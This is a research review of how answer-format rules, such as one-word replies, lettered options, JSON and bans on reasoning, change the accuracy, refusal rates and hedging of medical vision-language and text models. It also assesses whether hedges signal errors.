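On the direct question about pneumonia, the one-word rule raised Gemma's non-answers from 0 to 84 of 100 X-rays. Gemma's free answers had scored no better than answering "yes" to every image would, with 50 right, 50 wrong and an F1 of 0.67. Under the rule, it answered for only 16 X-rays and got 15 right. The rule therefore removed 35 right answers and 49 wrong ones.

Gemma's non-answers rose in 15 of the 24 combinations of task and phrasing, fell in 4 and stayed the same in 5. On the direct question, they rose from 12 to 95 for skin cancer and from 70 to 83 for histopathology, but barely changed for brain tumours. The two largest falls, from 59 and 44 to none, were on questions about whether a tissue image was normal or abnormal. Gemma nearly always answered when given lettered options, with 13 non-answers in 800 one-word replies. McLaughlin and colleagues describe Gemma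 as relatively consistent between the two conditions, which fits their summary table but not the detailed counts.

A one-word limit leaves room for "Unclear" or "Possibly", so the rule did not force Gemma to choose a side. The sorting of replies may also have contributed, because the judge can record a long reply that lists signs of pneumonia and adds a caution as positive, but may count the same view shortened to "Possible" as ambiguous. The counts do not show how often this happened. They do show that one-word rules don't always remove non-answers, even among four small models.

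### Whether one word reveals what a model can do

McLaughlin and colleagues argue that the one-word condition lets evaluators observe capability and refusal behaviour more directly. Their best evidence on capability is the direct pneumonia question. MedGemma gave no right answers in its free replies, but its one-word answers showed that it could recognise some pneumonias. LLaVA's results on brain tumours were similar. On the four phrasings without lettered options, its free replies contained 35 right answers, 3 wrong ones and 362 non-answers. Under the one-word rule, it got 271 right and 129 wrong.

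In other cases, the rule produced committed answers with little or no information in them. LLaVA-Med gave a one-word answer about every chest X-ray, which counts as full coverage, but scored exactly 50 out of 100 on all six phrasings. Its F1 scores show that it diagnosed pneumonia in none of the 100 images when the question listed lettered options, and in all 100 when it was asked directly.

The measured ability also depends on how the question is phrased. MedGemma's one-word answers on pneumonia were right 56 times when "Pneumonia" was option A and 75 times when it was option B. Neither figure is a better measure of the model's true ability, and a developer who tested only one order would judge the model differently depending on which order they chose.

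A poor score can also understate how much information a network has extracted from an image. Wang and colleagues matched the output of MedGemma's image encoder directly to the names of skin diseases. Without extra training, this method beat the full model by 8 to 13 percentage points on four datasets. Some of the information in the image was therefore lost between the encoder and the full model's answer.

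The claim about refusal behaviour is harder to defend. Under the rule, LLaVA, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma together gave 3 non-answers in 7,200 replies, so an evaluator who used only that condition would not learn that two of them often decline in free answers. The judge also put refusals, abstentions and evenly balanced hedges in one category, which hides what the models declined to do. Suresh and colleagues used a finer scheme. Their judge model recorded whether a refusal cited missing evidence, cited safety or gave no clear reason, counted hedged answers as attempts, and separately flagged replies that mixed refusal with an answer. Applying this scheme to MedGemma's 855 free non-answers would show how many were judgements about the image. How many wrong answers are acceptable in exchange for the extra right ones depends on how an evaluator weighs a wrong answer against a non-answer.

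### Describing the image before diagnosing

McLaughlin and colleagues also tested whether a model's description of an image would contain information that direct questions fail to elicit. They asked each model for two detailed descriptions of the image, one with a general request and one with a request that named the disease. GPT-5.1 then used only the description, without the image, to answer "Yes" or "No" to a question such as whether pneumonia was present.

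On a scale of 0 to 100, the F1 score for pneumonia rose from 59 with one-word answers to 64 with free answers for MedGemma, and from 54 to 65 for Gemma. Gemma's largest gain was on skin cancer, from 42 to 65. MedGemma's score for brain tumours barely changed, from 83 to 84, and all models stayed near chance on histopathology. The team concluded that descriptions recover part of the diagnostic signal, but that the difficulty of the task limits how much.

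Gemma's gains are less impressive than they look. Its one-word scores were low partly because it gave many non-answers, which the team counted as errors. Its free answers had already scored 67 on pneumonia and 57 on skin cancer. A program that replied "yes" to every image would score 67 on any of these tasks, so a score of 65 alone does not show diagnostic skill.

The test also cannot show whether the descriptions contained doubt. In effect, the team moved the one-word rule from the model that sees the image to GPT-5.1, which does not. GPT-5.1 had to choose "Yes" or "No", so a description that ended "these shadows could be fluid" became a plain diagnosis. The team observed no refusals, but the second step did not allow any.

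Wang and colleagues used one model for both steps, so it still had access to the image when it decided, and it could decline to diagnose. Besides the rise in abstention on masked images described earlier, they found that describing the image first improved accuracy for three other small models on two skin datasets, with gains of 0.5 to 17.6 percentage points across all six comparisons. The size of the gain depends on the model. Neither study compares a description followed by one word with a description followed by a free diagnosis.

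### Comparisons on 2026 frontier models

The four models are small, and each task has only 100 images. The six phrasings reuse those images, so the 600 replies are not independent. The counts do not necessarily apply to the much stronger models released in 2026. The closest tests of those models each differ from the work of McLaughlin and colleagues in at least one important way.

The study closest in design uses text without images. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 60 patient messages and asked how urgently each patient needed care. The accepted range of urgency included 78.7 per cent of free answers and 84.4 per cent of answers to prompts that demanded exactly one letter. On the four cases that were clear emergencies, 50.0 per cent of free answers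 and 20.8 per cent of single letters were rated as not urgent enough.

Here the short answers scored better, but about 60 per cent of the free answers made urgent care conditional, for example on a blood sugar reading that the patient had yet to take, which a single letter could not express. Two judge models converted each of these plans to one of four levels, and in the emergencies every low rating was for advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The difference in scores therefore reflects both a change in the advice and a change in how it was scored, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge. They had found the opposite effect in an earlier experiment on a single asthma case. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free replies but in none of 25 when it had to choose a letter, while two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

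Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, used patients' scans to test seven commercial and open systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on six difficult cases. Each system answered every case twice, once with a list of options and once without. Doctors graded both the reasoning and the final choice. In 16 of the 42 pairs of replies, one reply passed and the other failed. Ten pairs passed only without options and six only with them, so neither form was clearly easier.

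The graders noticed that a system could pass the open form by mentioning every reasonable treatment, which a forced choice did not allow. In another case, the options seemed to point systems towards an injury they had otherwise missed. But the evidence is thin, as one neck case accounts for six of the ten passes that occurred only without options. Each system answered each question once, and some gave different answers to the same question on different dates, so ordinary variation may explain part of the difference.

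Across the benchmark's 32 cases, no system that failed a case said it was unsure, asked for a better image or declined to answer. Requiring short answers would not have removed any expressions of doubt in cases like these, because the systems expressed none even with unlimited space. Sharma and colleagues chose the cases to defeat AI systems, so this result does not show how often the systems hedge in everyday use.

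Some refusals persist under a short-answer rule. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) asked the model to answer open questions about medical images with "a word or short phrase". It still refused 71 of 171 questions about microscope images. On a text test of rare diseases, its refusals were empty replies with a refusal code, which suggests that a safeguard blocked the request before the model wrote anything. An instruction about length would have little effect in such a case. On illustrated specialist questions, 62.5 per cent of the refusals concerned basic science, compared with 13.6 per cent of the questions it answered. This suggests that the subject of the question triggered the refusals, not the quality of the image. Okonkwo and colleagues had no free-answer condition, so they could not measure whether the rule prevented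 other refusals.

GPT-5 models' non-answers, by contrast, did depend on the evidence in a study by Xun and colleagues. When the team withheld the images from illustrated examination questions, the models sometimes left the answer blank and explained that the figure was missing. The team then made them guess on the refused questions and took the results as confirmation that the refusals reflected real uncertainty. Making models guess on the questions they had declined with the images present would address the main gap in the four-task study.

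A frontier model can abstain even when it must answer from a fixed list of labels. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026), GPT-5.4 had to label brain scans as glioblastoma (a tumour that starts in the brain), metastasis (a cancer that has spread there) or "UNSURE". With complete scans, it chose "UNSURE" in 3.3 per cent of cases for one type of MRI and 8.9 per cent for another. When the researchers removed slices from the scans, these rates rose to 73.3 and 90.0 per cent. A neuroradiologist who reviewed 30 of the reduced scans chose "UNSURE" for all of them. When the researchers explicitly advised the model to choose "UNSURE" if the evidence was insufficient, its rates rose to 80.0 and 97.8 per cent on reduced scans and barely changed on complete ones.

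## Format rules that change the answer itself

A short-answer rule can change a model's answer as well as hide its uncertainty. Suppose that, with no format rule, a model gives "pneumonia" a probability of 0.55 and "no pneumonia" 0.45, and replies that pneumonia is likely but not certain. If a one-word rule doesn't change those probabilities, the reply becomes "Yes" and only the uncertainty is lost. If the rule shifts them to 0.45 and 0.55, the reply becomes "No".

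Hidden doubt and altered answers need different remedies. A developer with access to the token probabilities may be able to recover hidden doubt, but the one-word rule has already affected those probabilities, so they do not show what the model would have answered without the rule. To find altered answers, an evaluator has to ask about the same images with and without the rule and compare the diagnoses. On chest X-rays, this comparison showed that the rule had changed some of MedGemma's diagnoses.

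### Nine probabilities and no chosen answer

In *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model*, Anay Sinhal, Amit Sinhal and Arpana Sinhal measured a much larger change. They tested MedGemma-27b, a bigger version of the MedGemma model used on the chest X-rays, with small square microscope images of bowel tissue (patches). The model had to tell apart nine tissue types, including fat, mucus, muscle and cancer. The validation set had 10,004 patches, and a second set from another clinical centre had 7,180.

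The two main prompts used the same descriptions of the tissue types. One asked for the three most likely types in order, with a probability for each. The other asked for a probability for each of the nine types and ended by telling the model not to add commentary, reasoning or a chosen answer. For both prompts, the researchers took the type with the highest probability as the model's answer.

With the ranked list, the model was right on 38.2 per cent of the validation patches and 42.2 per cent of those from the second centre. Guessing would score 11.1 per cent. On the patches for which both prompts produced a usable reply, the nine-probability prompt was less accurate by 14.8 and 13.4 percentage points respectively. Counting unusable replies as errors widened the gap to 17.3 and 16.9 points.

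These prompts differ in both the number of tissue types and the ban, so comparing them cannot separate the two effects. Sinhal and colleagues therefore wrote a third prompt that asked for nine probabilities but left out the ban. They tested it on 1,800 patches from each set, 200 of each tissue type.

| Prompt | Accuracy, validation | Accuracy, second centre | Usable replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top three, no ban | 38.7% | 39.5% | 99% |
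| Nine probabilities, no ban | 38.2% | 39.9% | 86% |
| Nine probabilities, with ban | 17.8% | 19.6% | 93–95% |

Removing the ban raised accuracy by 18.8 points on the validation patches and 19.1 on the others, again counting only patches with usable replies to both prompts. The number of types had no detectable effect on accuracy, although the experiment might not have detected a drop of about three points in one set and five in the other.

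Under the ban, the model's top answer was the same tissue type for 81 per cent of the validation patches, and it never chose two of the nine types. Without the ban, its most common answer accounted for 21 per cent. The probabilities under the ban were uneven, whereas they would have been spread evenly if the model were expressing general doubt. A reader would have seen confident figures that mostly favoured the wrong tissue and barely helped to tell right answers from wrong ones.

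### The blank-image test

For about one patch in 14, the prompt with the ban produced a zero for all nine tissue types, which looks like an abstention. To find the cause, Sinhal and colleagues replaced every patch with a uniform grey image. The prompt with the ban then produced nine zeros in all 1,800 replies. The top-three prompt nearly always produced the same plausible guess for an empty slide (background 0.70, fat 0.20 and debris 0.10). The nine-probability prompt without the ban never produced nine zeros.

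The researchers also tested images of random noise, which, like a grey square, contain no information about tissue. The prompt with the ban produced a full set of confident probabilities in 99.9 per cent of replies. If the model had been abstaining for lack of evidence, it should have declined to judge the noise too. The zeros seem to be a reaction to smooth, featureless images. The real patches that produced unusable replies were also concentrated in the two plainest classes, fat and empty background.

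The 1,800 replies to the grey image amount to little more than one observation, because every request was identical and the decoder picked the most probable token each time. The noise images differed from one another, so their results do not have this weakness.

### What the ban shares with a one-word rule

A one-word rule also excludes commentary and visible reasoning, but it requires the model to choose an answer, which the harmful sentence forbade. The third prompt removed all three prohibitions at once, so the experiment cannot show which one caused the harm.

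Sinhal and colleagues suspect that the ban on reasoning caused the loss of accuracy, because the model wrote about 480 tokens per reply without the ban and 86 with it. If they are right, a one-word rule could also lower accuracy. However, replies to the top-three prompt averaged only 37 tokens, which left no room for reasoning, and were about as accurate as the 480-token replies, so brevity alone did not cause the loss. They propose testing a prompt that allows reasoning but still forbids choosing an answer. If accuracy recovered, the ban on reasoning would be the cause.

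With another prompt, which asked for a single label and a confidence figure, the classifier scored 40.8 per cent on the full validation set, slightly better than with the ranked list. At the second centre, it scored 6.9 points worse than with the list. Asking for one label did not ruin the classifier's performance in either case, but the replies could contain other text besides the label, so this did not test one-word answers.

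A software limit on reply length had a separate effect. When the researchers removed the ban but kept their usual limit of 256 tokens, the model discussed each tissue type and usually hit the limit before giving the numbers, so only 10 to 13 per cent of replies were usable. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens increased this to 86 per cent.

### Format requests in text tasks

Research on text models has a longer record of formats that change answers. Lee and colleagues define the "format tax" as

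format tax = score with free answers − score with the required format.

Researchers measured how format requirements affect performance on mathematics, science, logic and writing tasks, using formats such as JSON, a common layout for machine-readable data. To separate the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it, they gave six open models the same prompts with and without a decoder that blocked invalid tokens. Of the 72 combinations of model, reasoning task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect. In 36 of those, the effect was already present when the prompt asked for the format without enforcing it. On average, the request lowered scores by 3.9 points and enforcement lowered them by another 1.6.

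Many more answers changed than these averages suggest. When the prompt requested a format, the models gave wrong answers to about 24 per cent of the questions they had got right in free text. Average accuracy fell by much less, so many other answers must have changed from wrong to right.

The tissue experiment is consistent with the finding about requests, because Sinhal and colleagues never used decoder enforcement, so the whole loss came from the wording of the prompt. But newer commercial models often avoided this loss. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano lost nothing on average when Lee and colleagues only requested a format. Enforcement still lowered GPT-5.4-nano's average by 15.9 points, mostly because of formats other than JSON.

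Letting a model answer freely and then convert its answer to the required format avoided most of the loss in quality. A judge model scored the open model Qwen3-32B's writing 6.8 points lower when it wrote directly in LaTeX, a typesetting language, than when it wrote freely. The loss was only 0.5 points when it wrote freely first and then converted the text. The same approach could be applied to a one-word rule by asking the model for a diagnosis in its own words and then, in a separate request, for the label.

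### Medical questions without images

A format can also improve answers. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave five small models written patient profiles and asked them to choose among 49 diseases. Asking for JSON instead of ordinary text raised the accuracy of all five by 11 to 30 percentage points. Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 41.6 to 60.3 per cent, and to 84.9 per cent with the developer's JSON mode, which guarantees valid output. The researchers suggest that a format prevents some mistakes in choosing an answer because it narrows the options.

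Format restrictions usually lowered scores on tasks that need several steps of reasoning. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on school mathematics problems fell from 76.6 to 49.3 per cent when the prompt specified a JSON layout. The order of the fields also mattered. On a puzzle about joining the last letters of words, the model scored 56.7 per cent in ordinary text and 1.8 per cent in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues found that in JSON mode it had always put the answer before the reasons, so the reasoning could not inform the answer.

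The gain on diagnosis and the loss on tissue patches are compatible because the formats differed. The 2024 formats had a fixed layout for the chosen diagnosis and a separate field for reasoning, whereas the harmful tissue prompt forbade both a choice and any reasoning. Neither result shows how a model performs when it must choose an answer without giving its reasoning.

*Single Answer Is Not Enough* (Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues, 2025) compared three forms of answer to medical examination questions: a letter from a list, a short open answer and a ranked list of answers. The effect on accuracy differed greatly among the 15 models tested. MedGemma-27b's accuracy hardly changed between multiple choice (49.0 per cent) and short answers (47.6 per cent). AlphaMed, a medical model trained with rewards for correct multiple-choice answers, fell from 40.5 to 9.5 per cent, while the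 general model Qwen2.5-7B rose from 13.4 to 43.2 per cent.

Some of these differences have causes other than changes in medical judgement. The researchers used another AI model to turn multiple-choice questions into open ones and left out those that did not convert, so the two sets are not identical. Some models also did not use the requested format, and the scoring program could not read their answers.

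Asking for more reasoning did not reliably help in this study. When Taveekitworachai and colleagues told MedGemma-27b to reason step by step, its multiple-choice accuracy fell from 49.0 to 32.7 per cent, though unreadable replies may explain part of the drop. The same model did far better on tissue patches when the prompt allowed reasoning, but the advice to let a model explain its answer still needs testing for each model and prompt.

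### Brief answers to false or open questions

A request for brevity can also change whether a model challenges the question. *Phare* includes questions based on satirical articles, such as which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions. The model should point out that the story is false, because just naming a country would imply that it is true. Requests for brief answers made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at this, by up to 20 per cent.

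According to The Decoder's news report on the test, *Confident user prompts make LLMs more likely to hallucinate*, the most affected models included Grok 2, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o mini, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed largely stable. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The same problem could arise with an image question such as "Which rib is broken?" when the X-ray shows no fracture, because a one-word reply cannot correct the question unless the prompt permits "None".

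When a question contains no false claim, a one-word rule mostly leaves the most popular answers unchanged. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gave 105 language models prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." and then repeated the questions without the one-word instruction. "Oak" made up 94 per cent of the one-word answers and 95 per cent of the unrestricted ones. "Rose" was the most common flower in both conditions, at 93 per cent with the instruction and 85 per cent without it, and "blue" was the most common colour, at 81 and 77 per cent.

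Individual models were less stable than these totals. Parikh scored each model by how unusual its answers were, and the scores with and without the rule correlated only moderately (0.58). Names were an exception to the general pattern. The painter named most often was Picasso under the rule and Vincent van Gogh without it, perhaps because "Picasso" is more natural as a one-word answer. A one-word rule could likewise push a model away from a diagnosis such as "basal cell carcinoma". But the census questions have many correct answers and no image, so they test a model's habits rather than its accuracy.

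### Whether only models near their limits lose accuracy

The same format can sharply reduce one model's accuracy without affecting another's. Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that following a format and solving the problem compete for a model's capacity, so the format reduces accuracy only when the problem already takes the model close to its limit.

Fan tested how a detailed JSON layout affected answers to 100 hard mathematics problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3 per cent with ordinary step-by-step answers and 88.7 per cent in JSON. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 62.3 to 34.3 per cent. On easy school problems, JSON changed each model's score by four points or less.

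Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on the hard problems fell from 88.7 to 52.5 per cent when it had to answer in JSON. An equally detailed prompt in plain prose gave 80.7 per cent, so the length and detail of the instructions explained only 8 of the 36 lost points. Many of Haiku's JSON replies hit the token limit before they were complete, but truncation cannot explain the whole pattern, because GPT-4o-mini lost just as much accuracy with four times the token limit. Haiku recovered most of its lost accuracy when it reasoned freely first and produced the JSON afterwards.

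Even a leading model was less accurate on harder problems when it had to answer in JSON. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2 per cent on competition mathematics with free-form answers and 91.0 per cent in JSON, a net loss of 7 problems out of 133.

One of Fan's conditions resembles a one-word rule. When the software forced GPT-4o-mini to submit its answer straight to another program, the model in practice wrote no reasoning first, and its score on competition mathematics fell from 60 to 10 per cent. Such problems depend on written steps far more than recognising a tissue does, so the size of that loss is weak evidence of what would happen with scans.

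The account's weak point is how to measure spare capacity. Haiku and Sonnet were equally accurate on the hard problems before Fan imposed the format, but only Haiku's accuracy fell sharply afterward. Fan concludes that accuracy alone does not predict how well a model performs under a format. But if the only sign of low capacity is the loss of accuracy, the account can explain any result after the fact without having predicted it.

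Sinhal and colleagues tested the account on images and measured spare capacity by accuracy with the ranked list. They gave three general-purpose models the same 1,800 patches from each centre and the same two prompts. The table counts unusable replies as errors.

| Model | Top three, validation | Nine with ban, validation | Loss in points, validation | Loss in points, second centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
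| Gemma-3-27b | 34.2% | 30.0% | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| MedGemma-27b | 38.3% | 16.9% | 21.4 | 20.5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 39.4% | 35.6% | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Gemma-4-31b | 57.3% | 54.5% | 2.8 | 2.3 |

All four models lost accuracy, but the size of the loss did not correspond to their skill at the task. Mistral-Small and MedGemma were almost equally accurate with the ranked list, yet MedGemma lost five to seven times as much. Gemma-3, the least accurate model with the ranked list, also lost far less than MedGemma. Truncation did not cause the losses, because none of the 34,368 replies in the main runs reached the token limit. Asking for nine probabilities did not reduce accuracy once the ban was removed, which is hard to explain if the extra output overloaded the model.

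This is good evidence against using accuracy to predict which models a format will harm. It is weaker evidence against Fan's wider idea, because the four models differ in design and training as well as in skill. MedGemma is the only one with medical training, which could explain its large loss, but a single medical model is not enough to establish that. All the replies also came through one university's server, which could have run MedGemma incorrectly.

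### Answer forms and larger models

Larger models can also give different answers to the same image when the answer format changes. Frontera Del Valle asked models where an object was in 200 everyday photographs and offered nine locations. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, chose correctly 68.5 per cent of the time when the options were English phrases and 20.0 per cent when they were pixel coordinates. The same change lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini by 11.1 percentage points, but GPT-4o showed no such drop.

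The small model's large losses came when the options used a notation that it could not interpret well, not from the compactness of the answer. In a related task about the colours of squares, it scored 84.4 per cent when it answered with a colour word and 83.8 per cent when it answered with a number that stood for the word. These results suggest that a yes/no rule in plain English is less risky than one that requires medical codes, although the study tested neither.

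*6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on 200 medical images, half of them showing unusual anatomy such as an extra finger or two kidneys fused into one. The questions had short, definite answers, such as the number of fingers. GPT-5 was right on 79.9 per cent of the ordinary images and 43.9 per cent of the unusual ones, compared with 91.2 and 83.0 per cent for medical students. Many of the models' wrong answers described normal anatomy. When the patient had more than five fingers, the models answered "five" in 74 per cent of cases.

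The researchers then rewrote the prompt in nine ways for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. One version was terse, and others asked the model to reason step by step, answer before explaining, describe the image first or reconsider its answer. None closed the gap between ordinary and unusual images, so a lack of room to explain was not the main cause of these models' errors.

A bigger change to the answer format did alter many replies. For the counting questions, Mayer and colleagues asked two models to draw a box around each finger, kidney or other structure, then counted the boxes. The count matched the model's earlier answer in only 62.0 per cent of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 46.3 per cent for Qwen3-VL 235B. The new answers were still poor on unusual anatomy, where Gemini's boxes gave the right count for 9.9 per cent of images, compared with 83.7 per cent for ordinary anatomy.

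Information about the patient in the prompt had an even larger effect. When the researchers told GPT-5 that an image probably showed unusual anatomy and supplied the matching answer, its accuracy on unusual images rose from 44 to 95 per cent. On ordinary images, where the supplied answer was wrong, its accuracy fell from 80 to 42 per cent. A developer who tests only the reply's length and layout could therefore miss a larger influence on the diagnosis.

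In another test, Mayer and colleagues added a sentence that allowed the answer "Unsure". Leading models gave that answer for an average of 3.1 per cent of the ordinary images and 2.5 per cent of the unusual ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick never gave it. The models were wrong far more often on the unusual images but did not answer "Unsure" more often.

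## Whether hedges tell readers anything about errors

Readers lose little from a one-word rule if the hedges it removes are unrelated to the model's errors, or if readers ignore hedges anyway. Researchers have tested both possibilities, though mostly with text questions and lay readers. Some tests examine spontaneous hedges, which a model adds without being asked about its confidence, and others use a confidence figure that the model gives on request.

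### Hedges and errors in text answers

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, gave five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version without its main subject. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They asked the models for accurate, concise answers and did not mention confidence. Two raters recorded whether each reply was right and how certain it sounded.

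The models hedged 24.7 per cent of their wrong answers and 11.1 per cent of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0 per cent of the time, compared with 40.2 per cent for unhedged answers.

A common measure of such a signal is the AUROC. This is the chance that the signal ranks a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If an answer is simply hedged or unhedged, the formula is

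AUROC = 0.5 + (share of wrong answers hedged − share of right answers hedged) ÷ 2,

which gives 0.5 + (0.247 − 0.111) ÷ 2 = 0.57. Sadi and colleagues, who also took account of emphatic wording such as "definitely", report 0.56.

Their percentages imply that the models gave 1,169 answers, of which 518 were wrong and 200 were hedged. A reader who checked every hedged answer would find 128 errors, compared with about 89 in 200 answers chosen at random. The other 390 errors would remain among the plain answers. Deleting the hedges would make errors somewhat harder to find, but this reader would miss most of them either way.

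The incomplete questions most closely resemble a scan that leaves out the important area. The models asked for the missing information or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they answered, they had to guess who the chief was, and their error rate rose from 39.1 to 52.0 per cent. Yet they hedged 27.3 per cent of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3 per cent of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

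These figures may understate how much doubt the models expressed. The raters counted answers with "likely" as plain statements, so some of the "unhedged" answers contained a mild hedge. The models may also have left out other hedges because they were asked for concise answers.

Radau (2026), in *MRI-Eval*, found no usable relation between hedging and errors. Four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered 1,365 questions about the physics of MRI and the operation of one manufacturer's scanners, with no answer options and no images. For every model, hedging predicted errors about as well as chance (AUROC of about 0.50). Even the best model got 39 per cent of the questions wrong, so there were plenty of errors to detect. Another AI model marked the answers and was sometimes too strict, which would weaken a real relation but could hardly hide a strong one.

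Hedges may be uninformative partly because training rewards them as a style. Developers often train models on pairs of replies in which a rater has marked one as better. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that when the rater was GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, its choices favoured hedged wording. When the preferred reply was instead chosen by a score for how well each reply fitted the image, hedges were about equally common in preferred replies (3,032) and rejected ones (2,977). A model trained on GPT-4V's choices could learn to write "might be" whether or not an image is clear.

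### Doubt about medical images

Neither of the two text experiments shows how hedges relate to errors on scans. Saadat and colleagues counted words in models' justifications for their answers to unanswerable image questions. "Is" appeared 2,033 times, "suggests" 222 times and "likely" 123 times. Saadat and colleagues interpret these counts as a sign of overconfidence, but "is" is common in any English text, and "suggests" was more frequent than "shows", which appeared 142 times. The counts also do not separate right answers from wrong ones.

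*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 vision-language models on multiple-choice questions about 1,680 medical images of eight kinds. It compared eight measures of uncertainty, all based on token probabilities or repeated answers rather than hedges. The best result was an AUROC of 0.72, for the largest Qwen model. For MedGemma-4B, the eight measures ranged from 0.51 to 0.58. Hedges based on the same signals would probably be no better at identifying errors.

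The uncertainty measures worked worst on the kinds of image where the models made the most mistakes. Measured uncertainty also barely changed when the researchers replaced the correct option with "None of the options is correct", even though accuracy fell sharply. A clinic could cause the same problem by giving a model a list of options that omits the patient's disease.

Asking a model for a confidence figure did not solve the problem. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) had MedGemma-4B answer medical image questions and then state its confidence. They also trained a version of the model to state its confidence more accurately. They gave it each training question with the real image and with a black one, and with original and altered answer options. It answered each version ten times, and the share of correct answers became the target for its stated confidence.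 The training questions came from the first test set in the table. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were correct.

| Test set | Accuracy before training | AUROC, before → after | Calibration error, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 70.5% | 0.63 → 0.93 | 0.15 → 0.18 |
| PMC-VQA | 45.5% | 0.53 → 0.64 | 0.45 → 0.10 |
| MedXpertQA | 23.8% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.66 → 0.18 |

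Before training, the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only modestly on the easiest set and not at all on the hardest. Training helped greatly on questions like those used in training, but much less on other questions. On MedXpertQA, the trained model's confidence was closer to its actual accuracy but still did not show which answers were wrong. A doctor would learn that the model was often wrong on such questions, but would not know which scans to check.

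Misleading prompts can make stated confidence even less useful. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* used image and text cases, and some of its prompts contained a false hint that appeared to come from an authority. With these prompts, the models' average stated confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

### Training hedges to match a model's consistency

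Developers can also train a model to match its hedges to how consistent its answers are. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, did this with three small text models. They asked each model every question ten times and measured how often the answers agreed. They then added a matching hedge to each answer, such as "possible" if about half of the answers agreed and "very likely" if 80 to 90 per cent did. They trained the model on these hedged answers.

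They scored each answer with

faithfulness = 1 − |certainty of the wording − consistency of the answer|.

If a model names the same film director in half of its answers but calls the name certain, the score is 1 − |1.0 − 0.5| = 0.5. An average score of 0.5 across all levels of consistency means the wording is unrelated to consistency. The original models scored 0.52 to 0.53 with a prompt that encouraged short answers, and 0.55 to 0.59 with one that asked them to express uncertainty. After training with hedges placed within sentences, they scored 0.71 to 0.79. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points in the one model with detailed accuracy results.

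The trained hedges show how consistent a model is, not how often it is right. A model that always gives the same wrong diagnosis would learn to call it "certain". In tests by Fazla and colleagues, agreement among MedGemma-4B's repeated answers had an AUROC of only 0.51, so hedges that matched this agreement perfectly would still be almost useless for finding the model's errors.

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reports that, on one set of factual questions, a text model trained to hedge conveyed its confidence more reliably than models that stated theirs as a number. It also notes that people differ considerably in how much doubt they read into the same phrase.

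### How lay readers respond to hedges

Even an accurate hedge is useful only if it changes what the reader does. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied this with a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and a vision-language model has to find it among 24 similar ones. The person cannot see which piece the model has placed. For the study, 210 British adults read recorded exchanges and decided whether to accept each move or step in. The model had placed the right piece about 36 per cent of the time.

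Each participant saw one version of the model's messages. The table leaves out a further group that could see the board.

| Version of the message | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, plus hedges on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% |
| Description, plus hedges where the model was uncertain | 60% | 50% |

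With the original messages, participants accepted right and wrong moves equally often. A precise description already helped, because readers could compare it with what the person had asked for. A one-word answer removes both this kind of detail and any hedge.

The researchers used the right answers to decide where to place the hedges in the third version. They hedged about half of the wrong moves, and acceptance of those moves fell from 59 to 34 per cent. No working system could place hedges this way, because it would need the right answers to identify its wrong moves.

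In the fourth version, the hedges followed the model's own estimate of its uncertainty and appeared on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. Acceptance of the hedged wrong moves fell from 57 to 41 per cent, which could be chance, and acceptance of the hedged right ones fell from 87 to 49 per cent. The researchers did not test the second drop for significance, but it suggests that poorly placed hedges can discourage people from accepting right answers.

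Of the moves the model hedged, 69 per cent were wrong, barely more than the 64 per cent or so expected if the hedges had been placed at random. The result therefore shows that readers respond to hedges even when the hedges carry very little information about errors. Spontaneous hedges in the experiment by Sadi and colleagues were somewhat more informative, with 64 per cent of hedged answers wrong compared with 44 per cent of all answers.

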